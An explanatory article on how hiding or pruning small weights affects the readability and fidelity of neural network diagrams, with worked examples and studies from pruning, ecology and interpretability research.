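# Hiding small weights to make a trained neural network readable

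## What does it mean to hide a network's small weights?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. A training procedure finds the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, and these contain whatever the network has learned. Each weight belongs to a connection between two parts of the network, so the obvious way to look inside is to draw the connections as lines. A drawing with more than a few hundred lines becomes a tangle, so people who inspect networks often hide the connections with small weights. It is hard to know how many connections a diagram can leave out and still show what the network has learned.

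### Units, layers and training

The working part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, and adds one further number of its own, the bias. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the sum is

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a fixed function to this sum. The result is its activation, the signal it sends on. Le Cun, Denker and Solla call this function the "squashing function" in *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early and influential paper on deleting weights. A common choice in later networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A sum of 0.9 gives an activation of 0.9, and a sum of −0.9 gives an activation of 0. When the inputs are positive, a positive weight therefore pushes a unit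 towards firing and a negative weight pushes it away from firing.

A network's units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, a term unrelated to hiding weights. The weights between two neighbouring layers form a weight matrix, a table with a row for each unit in the earlier layer and a column for each unit in the later one.

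A standard exercise is to train a network to recognise handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives it 784 inputs. The network's first weight matrix has 784 rows, so each column holds one weight per pixel. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a worked example from the popular programming library scikit-learn, displays columns as small pictures that show every weight in the column. This works only for the first layer, because weights in later layers don't correspond to pixels.

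Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. In the scikit-learn example, the loss falls from 0.44 after the first pass through the data to 0.055 after the eighth, and the network then correctly identifies about 95 percent of unseen digits.

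Ablation means removing part of a network, running it again on the same examples and measuring what changes. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) score individual weights this way in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A weight was helping if the loss rises when they remove it, and doing harm if the loss falls. Researchers can also ablate whole units, but they then have to choose a value to replace the unit's activation. Zero is the simple choice, but if a unit normally outputs 5, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead fix the unit at its average activation, which is called mean ablation.

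### How many lines a full picture needs

A small digit classifier might have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units each, and ten outputs. It would have 784 × 32 = 25,088 weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer, 32 × 32 = 1,024 between the two hidden layers, and 32 × 10 = 320 between the second hidden layer and the outputs. That makes 26,432 weights, plus 74 biases. If each weight were drawn as a line on a sheet of paper 20 centimetres wide, the input dots would be about a quarter of a millimetre apart, with 32 lines leaving each.

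The digit classifier is tiny by current standards. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, say neural networks have "millions to trillions of parameters" (weights and biases). Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), roughly a hundred million times as many as the digit classifier. Looking at one weight per second without a break, a person would need under seven and a half hours for the digit classifier and nearly 89,000 years for Kimi K3.

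So every picture of the connections in a network of any size is a selection, and the only choice is how to select.

### What the cut-off does

A neural network is usually drawn as a node-link diagram, with units as dots and weights as lines. The survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) describes many tools as using colour or line thickness to show the size and sign of each weight. Thresholding removes the lines for small weights, which are already faint or thin and hard to notice.

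The magnitude of a weight w, written |w|, is its size without its sign, so −1.5 has magnitude 1.5. The person making the picture chooses a cut-off t, and the picture includes a connection with weight w exactly when |w| ≥ t.

If a unit has incoming weights of 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.5, the lines for 2.0 and −1.5 stay in the picture and the other two disappear. The line for −1.5 stays because the cut-off applies to a weight's size, regardless of its sign. The density of the picture, the fraction of connections it keeps, is one half.

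If every input is 1 and the bias is 0, the unit's sum is 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. A reader who uses only the two drawn lines would get 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The two hidden weights add up to only 0.4, but they supply almost half of the result because the two large weights mostly cancel. Whether 0.5 is wrong depends on whether the small weights are still in the network, which the drawing doesn't show.

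### Hiding, pruning, and training for few weights

In display filtering, only the picture changes. The network keeps all four weights and goes on computing 0.9. Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, provide a plain case. They compared two kinds of network that had learned the same task, chaining small lookup tables, and drew the neurons as nodes and the weights as edges. "To prevent clutter" they left out every edge with a magnitude below 0.2 in the part of the network that reads the input, and below 0.17 in the part that produces the output. On average this kept the strongest one percent. (The networks had 512 hidden units, so a single matrix from that layer to itself holds 262,144 weights, and one percent of it is still some 2,600 lines.)

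Each line in such a picture stands for a weight that exists and is large. A missing line means only that the weight's magnitude is below the cut-off, so the two units may still be connected. Any accuracy reported alongside the picture is that of the full network, including the 99 percent of weights that are hidden.

Pruning changes the network. Le Cun and colleagues define deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there. If the 0.3 and the 0.1 are pruned from the example, the unit actually computes 0.5. The picture with two lines is then complete, and a reader can calculate with it, but it shows a different network. It applies to the original only to the extent that the two networks behave alike, which one can test by running both on the same inputs.

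Engineers who prune usually want a network that is smaller and takes less compute to run, rather than a readable one, and they usually retrain it after deleting weights. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) train a network, remove every connection whose weight falls below a threshold, and then retrain the remaining connections to compensate. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. They report that accuracy suffers significantly without the retraining.

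Retraining makes it harder to draw conclusions about the original network. In the four-weight example, it might raise the 2.0 to 2.4, which brings the sum back to 0.9 when every input is 1. The diagram would then show a weight of 2.4 that the original network never had, and the old and new units would still compute different sums for other inputs. Even if the retrained network is as accurate as the original, it may work differently.

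The remaining possibility is to train a network from the start to have few nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues do this with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, by zeroing all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A full diagram of such a network leaves out only weights that are exactly zero, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats the zeros as trivially interpretable. The drawback is that the viewer learns about a model made for this purpose, and may learn little about the ordinary, dense models that people use.

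Even these networks are too big to draw whole. One of Gao and colleagues' diagrams shows how a model picks the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the diagram shows only the nine that this behaviour uses. The other 32 also have nonzero weights, so a missing line can again stand for a connection that exists, this time left out because the task does not need it rather than because its weight is small.

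It is not always clear from a paper which of these practices produced a figure. Baan and colleagues write that they applied thresholding "to remove edges", which a reader could mistake for pruning, but they mean the edges in the drawing. To interpret any sparse-looking diagram, a reader needs to know whether the network that produced the reported results still had the connections missing from the drawing.

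### The bet behind the practice

Someone who hides a network's small weights assumes that they have little effect and that the large weights show what the network has learned.

It is sensible to start by assuming that small weights matter little. If the signals arriving at a unit are all of similar size, each connection contributes in proportion to the size of its weight. Many training procedures also penalize large weights, so a weight that does nothing to lower the loss tends to shrink. The sizes of all the weights can be read directly from the network, whereas ablation requires running the network again for each weight. Le Cun and colleagues considered ablating each weight in a network with some 2,600 parameters but dismissed this as prohibitively laborious.

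They call the change in the loss from deleting a parameter its saliency, and write that "other things being equal, small-magnitude parameters will have the least saliency". The condition "other things being equal" is important, because their paper aimed to get beyond the assumption that magnitude and saliency are the same. When they deleted weights from a digit recogniser in order of magnitude, the error grew considerably faster than when they used their own estimate of saliency. Deleting weights at random did far worse than either. Magnitude is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to a weight's importance.

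*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a neural network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. To make their pictures, the researchers generally looked at the largest weights, because the long tail of small ones is impractical to inspect. They say they do not know how much of the explanation lies in those small weights.

Hiding small weights can mislead a reader because a small weight can matter. Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* describes a network with nine weights trained on the XOR problem, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the weight of smallest magnitude broke the network, and no amount of further training on the remaining eight brought the error back to zero. A diagram with its cut-off just above that weight would show eight of the nine connections and still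 omit one that the solution needs. In some networks trained from other random starting weights, the smallest weight could be deleted safely, but its size did not indicate whether this was the case.

Hiding small weights can also fail because a large weight does not matter. Turner and colleagues trained a very small language model and worked out how strongly each fragment of text directly promotes each possible next fragment. The strongest such connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually override this connection, and whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse. A reader who drew only the largest weights from "IN" would put this connection first and then try to explain it.

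These failures call for opposite changes to the cut-off. Lowering it brings back small weights that matter, along with many that don't. Raising it removes many useless weights, but the largest of them remain and make up a larger share of what is shown. A cut-off could still work if useful and useless weights fell into separate ranges of size, but Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude in the tiny language model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had already reported the same overlap in an earlier model.

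## How is the cut-off chosen, and what have people read from the pictures?

No cut-off cleanly separates useful weights from useless ones, but anyone who draws a large network has to choose a cut-off. Different rules for choosing it hide different parts of the network.

### Choosing which lines to draw

The simplest rule is a single cut-off for the whole network. Every line then means the same thing, so a reader can compare connections across layers. This works poorly when layers differ in the typical size of their weights. Suppose the weights in one layer have a standard deviation of 0.1 around an average of zero, and those in the next layer have a standard deviation of 0.01. If both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a cut-off of 0.1 keeps about a third of the lines in the first layer and none in the second, which then looks disconnected. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull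 Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, measured twelve language models and found that the scale of the weights varied more than tenfold across model families and layers.

Setting a separate cut-off for each layer, such as one standard deviation of that layer's weights, keeps some lines visible in all of them. But the faintest line might then represent a weight of 0.1 in one layer and 0.01 in the next, and a layer that contributes almost nothing looks as busy as its neighbours. Readers can allow for this only if the author reports every cut-off, as Baan and colleagues did.

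Some people instead keep the k largest incoming weights of each unit. Every unit then keeps some inputs, which helps when studying one unit at a time. But the rule makes very different units look alike. With k = 3, a unit with one weight of 5 and 99 weights of 0.1 is drawn with three incoming lines, and so is a unit with 100 weights close to 1. For the second unit, the rule hides 97 connections that are about as strong as the three it keeps, so the choice of those three is nearly arbitrary. The rule can also hide a unit's strongest outgoing connection if the receiving unit has k stronger inputs.

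With a fixed density, the person drawing the network chooses what fraction of the lines to keep, say the one percent with the largest weights by magnitude, and that fraction determines the cut-off. The number of lines is then predictable, which helps when space on the page is limited. But networks of the same size all get the same number of lines, even if their weights are random, so the number doesn't show whether a network concentrates its large weights in a few connections or spreads them over thousands.

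All these rules use only the size of the weights. A statistical test instead compares each connection with what training on meaningless data would have produced, and hides those that could be due to chance. Ecologists used such a test on small neural networks in the early 2000s.

### Fading instead of cutting

A hard cut-off of 0.5 hides a weight of 0.49 but shows one of 0.51. Graded drawing avoids this jump by keeping every connection and making the weak ones thin or transparent. NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistics language R, does this by default. It makes each line's thickness proportional to the relative magnitude of the weight and draws positive weights in black and negative ones in grey.

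A Hinton diagram shows a weight matrix as a grid of squares instead of lines. Matplotlib's *Hinton diagrams* draws positive weights as white squares and negative weights as black squares on a grey background. Each square's area is proportional to the weight's magnitude, as SciPy's *Hinton diagrams with matplotlib* specifies. For incoming weights of 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the smallest square has a twentieth of the area of the largest, but its sides are more than a fifth as long, so it remains visible where a line a twentieth as thick might not.

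Geoffrey Hinton introduced these diagrams in the 1980s as a tool for debugging networks, according to *Why Hinton Diagrams?*, the guide to another R package, gghinton. The guide recommends them over heatmaps, which show magnitude by colour, because people judge areas more accurately than shades. Another advantage it lists is that weights near zero are "nearly invisible".

Graded drawing also hides small weights, below a size that depends on the printer and the reader's eyesight. The gghinton guide warns that the squares become tiny in matrices larger than about 50 by 50. A 512 by 512 matrix printed 20 centimetres wide gives each weight a cell 0.4 millimetres wide, and a weight one hundredth as large as the biggest gets a square 0.04 millimetres across. The biggest weight also sets the scale for all the others. Unless the user supplies a maximum, Matplotlib's code uses the largest magnitude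 rounded up to a power of two. If a matrix of weights around 0.2 contains a single weight of 20, the maximum becomes 32, and the ordinary weights get squares that fill less than one percent of their cells.

An author who hides every weight below a fixed cut-off can report that number. Graded drawing, which gives smaller weights thinner or fainter lines, preserves more in a small network. In a large network, it effectively hides the smallest weights too, but without a stated cut-off.

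### What a cut-off costs

One way to measure what a picture leaves out is to square every weight, add up the squares, and ask what share of the total belongs to the weights on display. For normally distributed weights with an average of zero, there is an exact answer. Let the cut-off be c standard deviations, let φ(c) be the height of the standard bell curve at c, and let Φ(c) be the area under the curve to the left of c. Then

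fraction of weights kept = 2[1 − Φ(c)]

share of the sum of squares kept = 2[1 − Φ(c)] + 2cφ(c)

The extra term 2cφ(c) appears because the weights kept are the large ones, which count for more when squared. With the cut-off at one standard deviation, the fraction kept is 0.32 and the extra term is 0.48, so 32 percent of the weights account for 80 percent of the sum of squares. With the cut-off at two standard deviations, 5 percent of the weights account for 26 percent.

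The trade-off is better when the weights have heavier tails, meaning more very large values than in a bell curve. The last column of the table gives the result of keeping the same fraction of weights when they come from a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails.

| Cut-off for normal weights | Weights kept | Sum of squares kept, normal | Sum of squares kept, double exponential |
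|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 32% | 80% | 89% |
| 2 | 5% | 26% | 40% |
| 2.58 | 1% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 7% |

A picture with few enough lines to read therefore probably omits most of the sum of squared weights. If the weights are normally distributed, showing even half of that sum takes the largest 12 percent of them, which is more than 30,000 lines for a 512 by 512 matrix.

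If the inputs to a unit vary independently and with the same variance s², the variance of the unit's sum is s²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). Each weight then accounts for a share of the variation equal to its share of the sum of squares. Under these conditions, the sum calculated from the weights left visible at a cut-off of one standard deviation has a correlation of √0.80, or about 0.89, with the true sum. At two standard deviations, the correlation is only 0.51.

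The measure fails when inputs are correlated or when some are much larger than others. For example, in the unit with weights 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the two large weights account for 98 percent of the sum of squares, but if all four inputs are always equal, those two contribute only about 56 percent of the unit's sum. Activations inside a trained network usually have both problems to some degree, so the percentages in the table are a rough guide to what a picture omits.

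### How real weights are distributed

Most of the weights in large language models roughly follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. For each weight matrix, Ding discarded the largest and smallest tenth of the magnitudes and fitted a curve to the rest. The fit gives a number for the curve's shape, which is about 1.20 when the weights are normally distributed. In the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, the typical value for a model was between 1.186 and 1.204. The main exceptions were the query and key matrices, which determine which parts of the text the model draws on at each point. Where a model stored these separately, their weights differed measurably from a normal distribution and were usually more spread out.

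Random starting weights have this normal shape too. Ding compared the feed-forward matrices before and after training in five models with published starting weights. The weights had changed a lot, but the distribution of their magnitudes had kept nearly the same shape. A histogram of the weights therefore shows no obvious gap between what the network learned and what it started with, and no natural place for a cut-off. The best candidate for a cut-off would be a matrix like one in an early layer of a Qwen model, which had a second group of unusually small weights, many of them in entire channels that training had suppressed.

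Ding's fit leaves out the largest tenth of the weights, which is the part a sparse picture shows. Training leaves isolated outliers there that are far larger than the rest. Earlier measurements that Ding reviews differ on how heavy the tails are. Si and colleagues argued in 2025 that the weights of large models stay approximately normally distributed throughout training. Fortuin and colleagues found heavy tails in fully connected networks in 2022, and Dotzel and colleagues surveyed thirty networks in 2024 and also found that heavier-tailed curves fit better. For many networks, the normal column of the table probably somewhat understates how much of the total the largest weights account for, but the tails would have to be very heavy for one percent of the weights to make up most of it.

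### Pictures of small networks

Ecologists began using neural networks in the mid-1990s to predict things like fish yields and nest sites, and they wanted to know what the networks had learned. Their networks were small enough to draw every connection. Stacy and Uygar Özesmi's neural interpretation diagram, from 1999, shows the inputs on one side, the hidden units in the middle and the output on the other. Thicker lines represent larger weights, with positive weights in black and negative weights in grey.

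To read the diagram, one follows a path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. A larger input pushes the output up if both lines on the path have the same colour, and down if the colours differ. Kingston, Maier and Lambert add in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that two inputs interact when they enter the same hidden unit with opposite signs.

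In *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan pair the diagram with a relevance score for each input, which is the sum of the input's squared weights divided by the total for all inputs. They also rescale the inputs to the same average and standard deviation, which meets one of the two conditions for squared weights to be a fair measure. They consider diagrams with 20 or more variables too complicated to give any insight.

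A model of red-winged blackbirds shows what people learned from these pictures. In *Generalizability of Artificial Neural Network Models in Ecological Applications*, Özesmi, Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a nest in a Connecticut marsh would produce at least one fledgling. It had five inputs, including water depth and nest height, four hidden units and 24 connections. A larger network with 20 hidden units and 120 connections fitted the training data a little better, but the researchers preferred the small one, partly because its behaviour made more sense given what they knew about blackbirds.

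They read one rule per hidden unit from the diagram. One unit raised the prediction for a nest in flimsy vegetation if the nest was high up and over deep water. Another lowered it for a high nest in shallow water, far from open water. A biologist can argue with rules like these, which would have been hard to see in a table of weights.

The network generalized badly. The researchers measured how often it ranked a successful nest above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.75 on the marsh where it was trained, but 0.47 and 0.53 on a second Connecticut marsh in two different years. The rules may describe the network well, but they are poor evidence about blackbirds in general, because even a complete picture of what a network has learned can include patterns peculiar to its training data.

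### Testing connections against chance

Some lines in a small diagram may be there only because training has to end up with some set of weights. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the “black box*”, introduced a randomization test for this problem. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the real data. For every path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, multiply the two weights and record the product. Adding up an input's products over all hidden units gives its overall connection weight.
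2. Shuffle the correct answers among the training examples, so that the inputs no longer carry information about them.
3. Train a network on the shuffled data and record the same products and sums.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times. The results show how large each value gets when there is nothing to learn.
5. Compare the real values with this range. If a value does not stand out, for instance because it fails to exceed 95 percent of the shuffled ones, treat the connection or input as insignificant and remove it.

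Özesmi and colleagues recommend drawing the interpretation diagram after this step, when fewer lines remain. A missing line then means that training on shuffled data often produces a weight as large, so the test can keep a modest weight and remove a big one.

Kingston and colleagues tried a variant on data with a known answer. They generated a series of numbers in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, with weights of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. Their network received the previous fifteen values as inputs, so twelve of them were irrelevant. After one round of testing, the network had lost some hidden units but still had all fifteen inputs. Its largest overall connection weights, about 3.5 each, belonged to the values twelve and thirteen steps back, both irrelevant. The weights for the three relevant inputs had magnitudes between 0.9 and 1.3. A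 magnitude cut-off of 2 would have left only the two irrelevant inputs in the picture.

Repeating the test and retraining after each removal solved the problem. This took four rounds with one training method and seven with another, and both ended with exactly the three correct inputs. The weights in the four-round network were 0.315, −0.680 and −0.555, close to the true ones. Prediction error on the noisy data would not have revealed the difference, since it was 0.542 with fifteen inputs and 0.544 with three. However, the final picture shows the retrained network, not the one with fifteen inputs.

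The test is hard to scale up because each shuffle needs a full training run, which is easy for a network with 24 connections but infeasible for a large language model. The 95 percent level also lets through about one in twenty useless connections. If every weight in a 512 by 512 matrix were useless, about 13,000 would still pass, and the picture would still be unreadable.

Later work also uses shuffling but measures different things. *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* tests how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, which avoids interpreting the weights. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* applies a similar test to small circuit models fitted to neural responses. Control models fitted to shuffled responses can still perform the task, so comparing them with models fitted to the real responses can separate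 connections that the task alone would produce from those that depend on the recorded responses.

### Which measure finds the important inputs?

The test uses products of weights that keep their signs, while Garson's algorithm, an older and more popular score from 1991, uses absolute values. Suppose an input reaches two hidden units with a weight of 2 each, and these units feed the output with weights of 1 and −1. The two paths contribute 2 and −2, so the overall connection weight is 0. Garson's algorithm ignores the minus sign and counts both paths toward the input's importance. Someone who judges an input by the thickness of its lines makes the same mistake.

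In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared the commonly used measures on simulated data for which they had set the importance of each input. The ranking by signed connection weights had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm scored lowest. A recent clinical study of Crohn's disease, *Interpretable Artificial Neural Network Models for Predicting Anti-Adalimumab Immune Complex*, still uses Garson's algorithm to explain a classifier.

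Olden had helped to introduce the winning measure, though the simulated data at least gave every method the same known target. The measure has a more serious limit. When Kingston and colleagues applied it to their fifteen-input network, two irrelevant inputs ranked highest. Signed products can summarize the weights well but still misrepresent the data if the network has fitted noise.

### Reading the weights of an image model

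Large image models pose a further difficulty, because their hidden units have no names. An ecologist knows that a line starts at "water depth", but in the middle of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Voss and colleagues studied in *Visualizing Weights*, a line connects one numbered unit to another. They labelled each unit with a feature visualization, an image generated to show what the unit responds to. They compare these images to the variable names someone adds while decoding a compiled program.

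Once they had labels, the researchers chose a unit, picked the inputs with the largest weights and displayed those weights as small grids. They used grids because InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, and each pair of units has a weight for each relative position. They also made one visualization for each position from all the input weights there. For a unit that detects cars, these showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. Such visualizations show much more than a list of strong connections, though they can fail where one position responds to several unrelated things.

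The interesting relationship often spans more than one layer. In those cases, the researchers multiplied the weight matrices between two distant layers to get what they call expanded weights, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between or replacing them with linear ones. (Later work on language models uses the related term virtual weights.) For example, one unit responds to images that are black and white in the centre. Its five strongest inputs in the previous layer mostly distinguish black and white from colour, which explains only part of the behaviour. The eighteen strongest expanded weights from a layer further back showed that these connections together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

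In a network with one hidden layer, the expanded weight from an input to the output is the same as Olden and Jackson's overall connection weight. Both are found by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products, so paths with opposite signs cancel. This cancellation was an advantage in the ecologists' comparison, but in InceptionV1 it can hide a connection that matters.

The example is a boundary detector, a unit that responds where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. It takes input from units that each detect one direction of the change. Suppose a fine-texture unit excites one of these with a weight of 1 and inhibits the unit for the opposite direction with a weight of −1, and both feed the boundary detector with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so any cut-off would hide it. But if the fine-texture unit has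 an activation of 1 and nothing else is active, the ReLU turns the inhibited unit's −1 into 0, and the boundary detector receives 1. Judging by the expanded weights in the real network, fine texture has no effect on the boundary detector, but it actually excites or inhibits the detector depending on the context. To catch such cases, the researchers suggest looking at the strongest effect one unit can have on another, or at the effect it has for particular images.

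They also tried to avoid choosing individual lines by using factorization, which replaces a large set of weights with a few patterns that can be mixed to approximate the whole set. Two patterns, one for fine texture and one for coarse, could largely describe six units that detect changes between the two. Showing three such patterns as colour channels also gave a quick overview of many units at once. It revealed that the last layers of some image models have weights in horizontal bands, which a picture of the few strongest connections could easily have left out.

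Each pattern is still a mixture of many units, and the researchers displayed only five of them for each texture pattern. A pattern can also combine things that the network treats separately. For example, a basic factorization for the boundary detector puts both directions of change into the same component. The network also applies its nonlinear functions to units rather than to patterns, which makes a calculation harder to follow from one layer to the next.

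Even with these methods, Voss and colleagues could not say how much they were missing by looking mainly at the largest weights. They suspected it could be a lot, because many units respond to several unrelated things, and some of those responses might depend on weights too small to appear in the picture. They wrote that networks trained to have few weights might remove the problem, but in 2021 it was speculative whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones.

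## Is a small weight an unimportant one?

A connection's importance depends on its weight, the signal it carries, what the unit's other connections contribute, and how much the loss changes when the unit's sum changes. A magnitude cut-off is based only on the weight.

### Weight times input

A connection adds the product of its weight and its input to the receiving unit's sum:

contribution = w × x

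In the earlier example of a unit with weights 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, every input was 1, so each contribution equalled its weight. Suppose the third input is 20 instead.

| Weight | Input | Contribution | Drawn at a cut-off of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | yes |
| −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | yes |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6.0 | no |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | no |

The sum is now 6.6, and most of it comes from a hidden connection. A reader who calculates with the two drawn lines still gets 0.5.

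Large language models do have inputs this unequal. Earlier work found that models above roughly six billion parameters develop a few internal features with values about 100 times larger than typical, and that setting those features to zero badly damages the model's predictions. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on this finding by scoring each weight by |w| × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the weight's input over a sample of text. Scores are compared only among weights that feed the same unit. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B by this score lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60 to 54 percent, while removing half by magnitude lowered it to 47.

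But a large contribution can be uninformative. If the third input is 20 on every example, the connection adds 6.0 every time and works like a bias. Someone could leave the line out, add 6.0 to the bias, and predict the unit's sum just as well. The connection would look vital under zero ablation but useless under mean ablation. Sun and colleagues' score would rank it first because the score uses the size of the input rather than its variation.

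Magnitude is the right criterion only when nothing is known about the inputs. *Lookahead* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the reason as an inequality. The error in a layer's output is at most the square root of the sum of the squared hidden weights, multiplied by the size of the input, computed the same way. For the two hidden weights, this limit is √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32 times the size of the input. When every input is 1, the limit is 0.63 and the actual error is 0.4; when the third input is 20, they are 6.35 and 6.1.

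Hiding the smallest weights makes this limit as low as possible for a given number of hidden lines. The limit is the true worst case for a single unit but can be too pessimistic for a whole layer, so *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) describes the magnitude rule as solving a relaxed version of the worst-case problem. Anyone who can run the network on some examples knows more about its inputs than this argument assumes.

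### The same network with different weights

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary in a network of ReLU units. In the earlier example, the unit has weights 2.0, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and every input is 1, so it sends 0.9 to the next layer if its outgoing weight is 1. Dividing its incoming weights by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten reduces the sum to 0.09, which the ReLU does not change, and the next layer still receives 0.09 × 10 = 0.9. The output stays the same for every input, because multiplying a sum by a positive number before the ReLU has the same effect as multiplying afterwards. But the incoming weights are now 0.2, −0.15, 0.03 and 0.01, and a cut-off of 0.5 hides all four.

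*Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines neuron-wise rescaling as multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ. Every hidden unit can have its own λ, so one network has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights, each with its own picture.

In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) tested how much rescaling can harm pruning by magnitude. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, then multiplied the weights into randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096 and divided the weights out of those channels by the same factors to compensate. They removed the smallest 80 percent of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained. Because of the reset, the rescaling could affect only which weights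 were removed. The final accuracy was 15.8 percent with the rescaling and 66.5 percent without it. When they removed 40 percent of the weights, accuracy was 63.1 percent with the rescaling and 68.8 percent without it, and at 10 percent there was hardly any difference.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce factors of 4,096. Still, some ways of normalizing the weights before drawing them remove the problem, while others only appear to. The table applies three of these methods to the original unit and to the version with its incoming weights divided by ten.

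| Treatment | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, −1.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, −0.15, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Divide the whole layer by one number, here 0.5 | 4.0, −3.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, −0.3, 0.06, 0.02 |
| Give each unit's incoming weights a length of 1 | 0.79, −0.60, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.79, −0.60, 0.12, 0.04 |
| Balance incoming against outgoing weights | 1.26, −0.94, 0.19, 0.06 | 1.26, −0.94, 0.19, 0.06 |

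Dividing all the weights in a layer by their typical size, or giving each layer its own cut-off, corrects for differences between layers but not for differences between units in the same layer.

Scaling each unit's incoming weights to a length of 1 (the square root of the sum of their squares, bias included) does work. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) shows that any ReLU network can be put in this form without changing its function. The rescaling has to proceed forward from the input, because dividing a unit's incoming weights by their length means multiplying its outgoing weights by the same amount. But every unit's incoming lines then look equally strong to a reader, even if the unit barely affects the next layer.

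*Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by balancing the network, rescaling each unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. In the example both lengths become 1.59, and a unit with weak outgoing weights would end up with faint lines on both sides. Each adjustment upsets the balance of neighbouring layers, so the procedure goes through the network repeatedly. Stock and colleagues prove that it reaches the same set of weights wherever it starts, and that this set has the smallest sum of squares of all equivalent sets. A training penalty on squared weights therefore pushes a network towards balance, which may be why cutting by raw magnitude works as well as it does.

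Despite their names, two common training techniques, weight normalization and batch normalization, don't standardize the size of a unit's weights. Weight normalization stores the weights as a direction and a separate length. The length can take any value, so, as Stock and colleagues point out, weight normalization doesn't balance the network. Batch normalization divides each unit's sum by its typical spread and then multiplies by a trained scale factor. If a unit's incoming weights become ten times larger, the division cancels the change, so the outgoing weights don't need adjusting. The sizes of the incoming weights therefore show the relative strength of the unit's inputs, but not how strong the unit is overall.

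One can also rank the weights by a score that rescaling doesn't affect, instead of normalizing them. Park and colleagues multiply |w| by the length of the vector of weights entering the sending unit and the length of the vector of weights leaving the receiving unit, and include the scale factors where there is batch normalization. In a digit classifier with four hidden layers, they could cut the network to 38 percent of its weights this way, without retraining, before accuracy began to fall. When they ranked by magnitude, they had to keep 54 percent. Rescaling either of the two connected units doesn't change their score, but rescaling units further away can. Gonon and colleagues avoid this by taking every path from input to output that uses the weight, multiplying the magnitudes along each path, and adding up the products. When they cut 80 percent of the weights using this score, accuracy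 was 66.0 percent with or without the rescaling. On the network as trained, this was slightly worse than ranking by magnitude, so the original scales can't have been badly out of balance.

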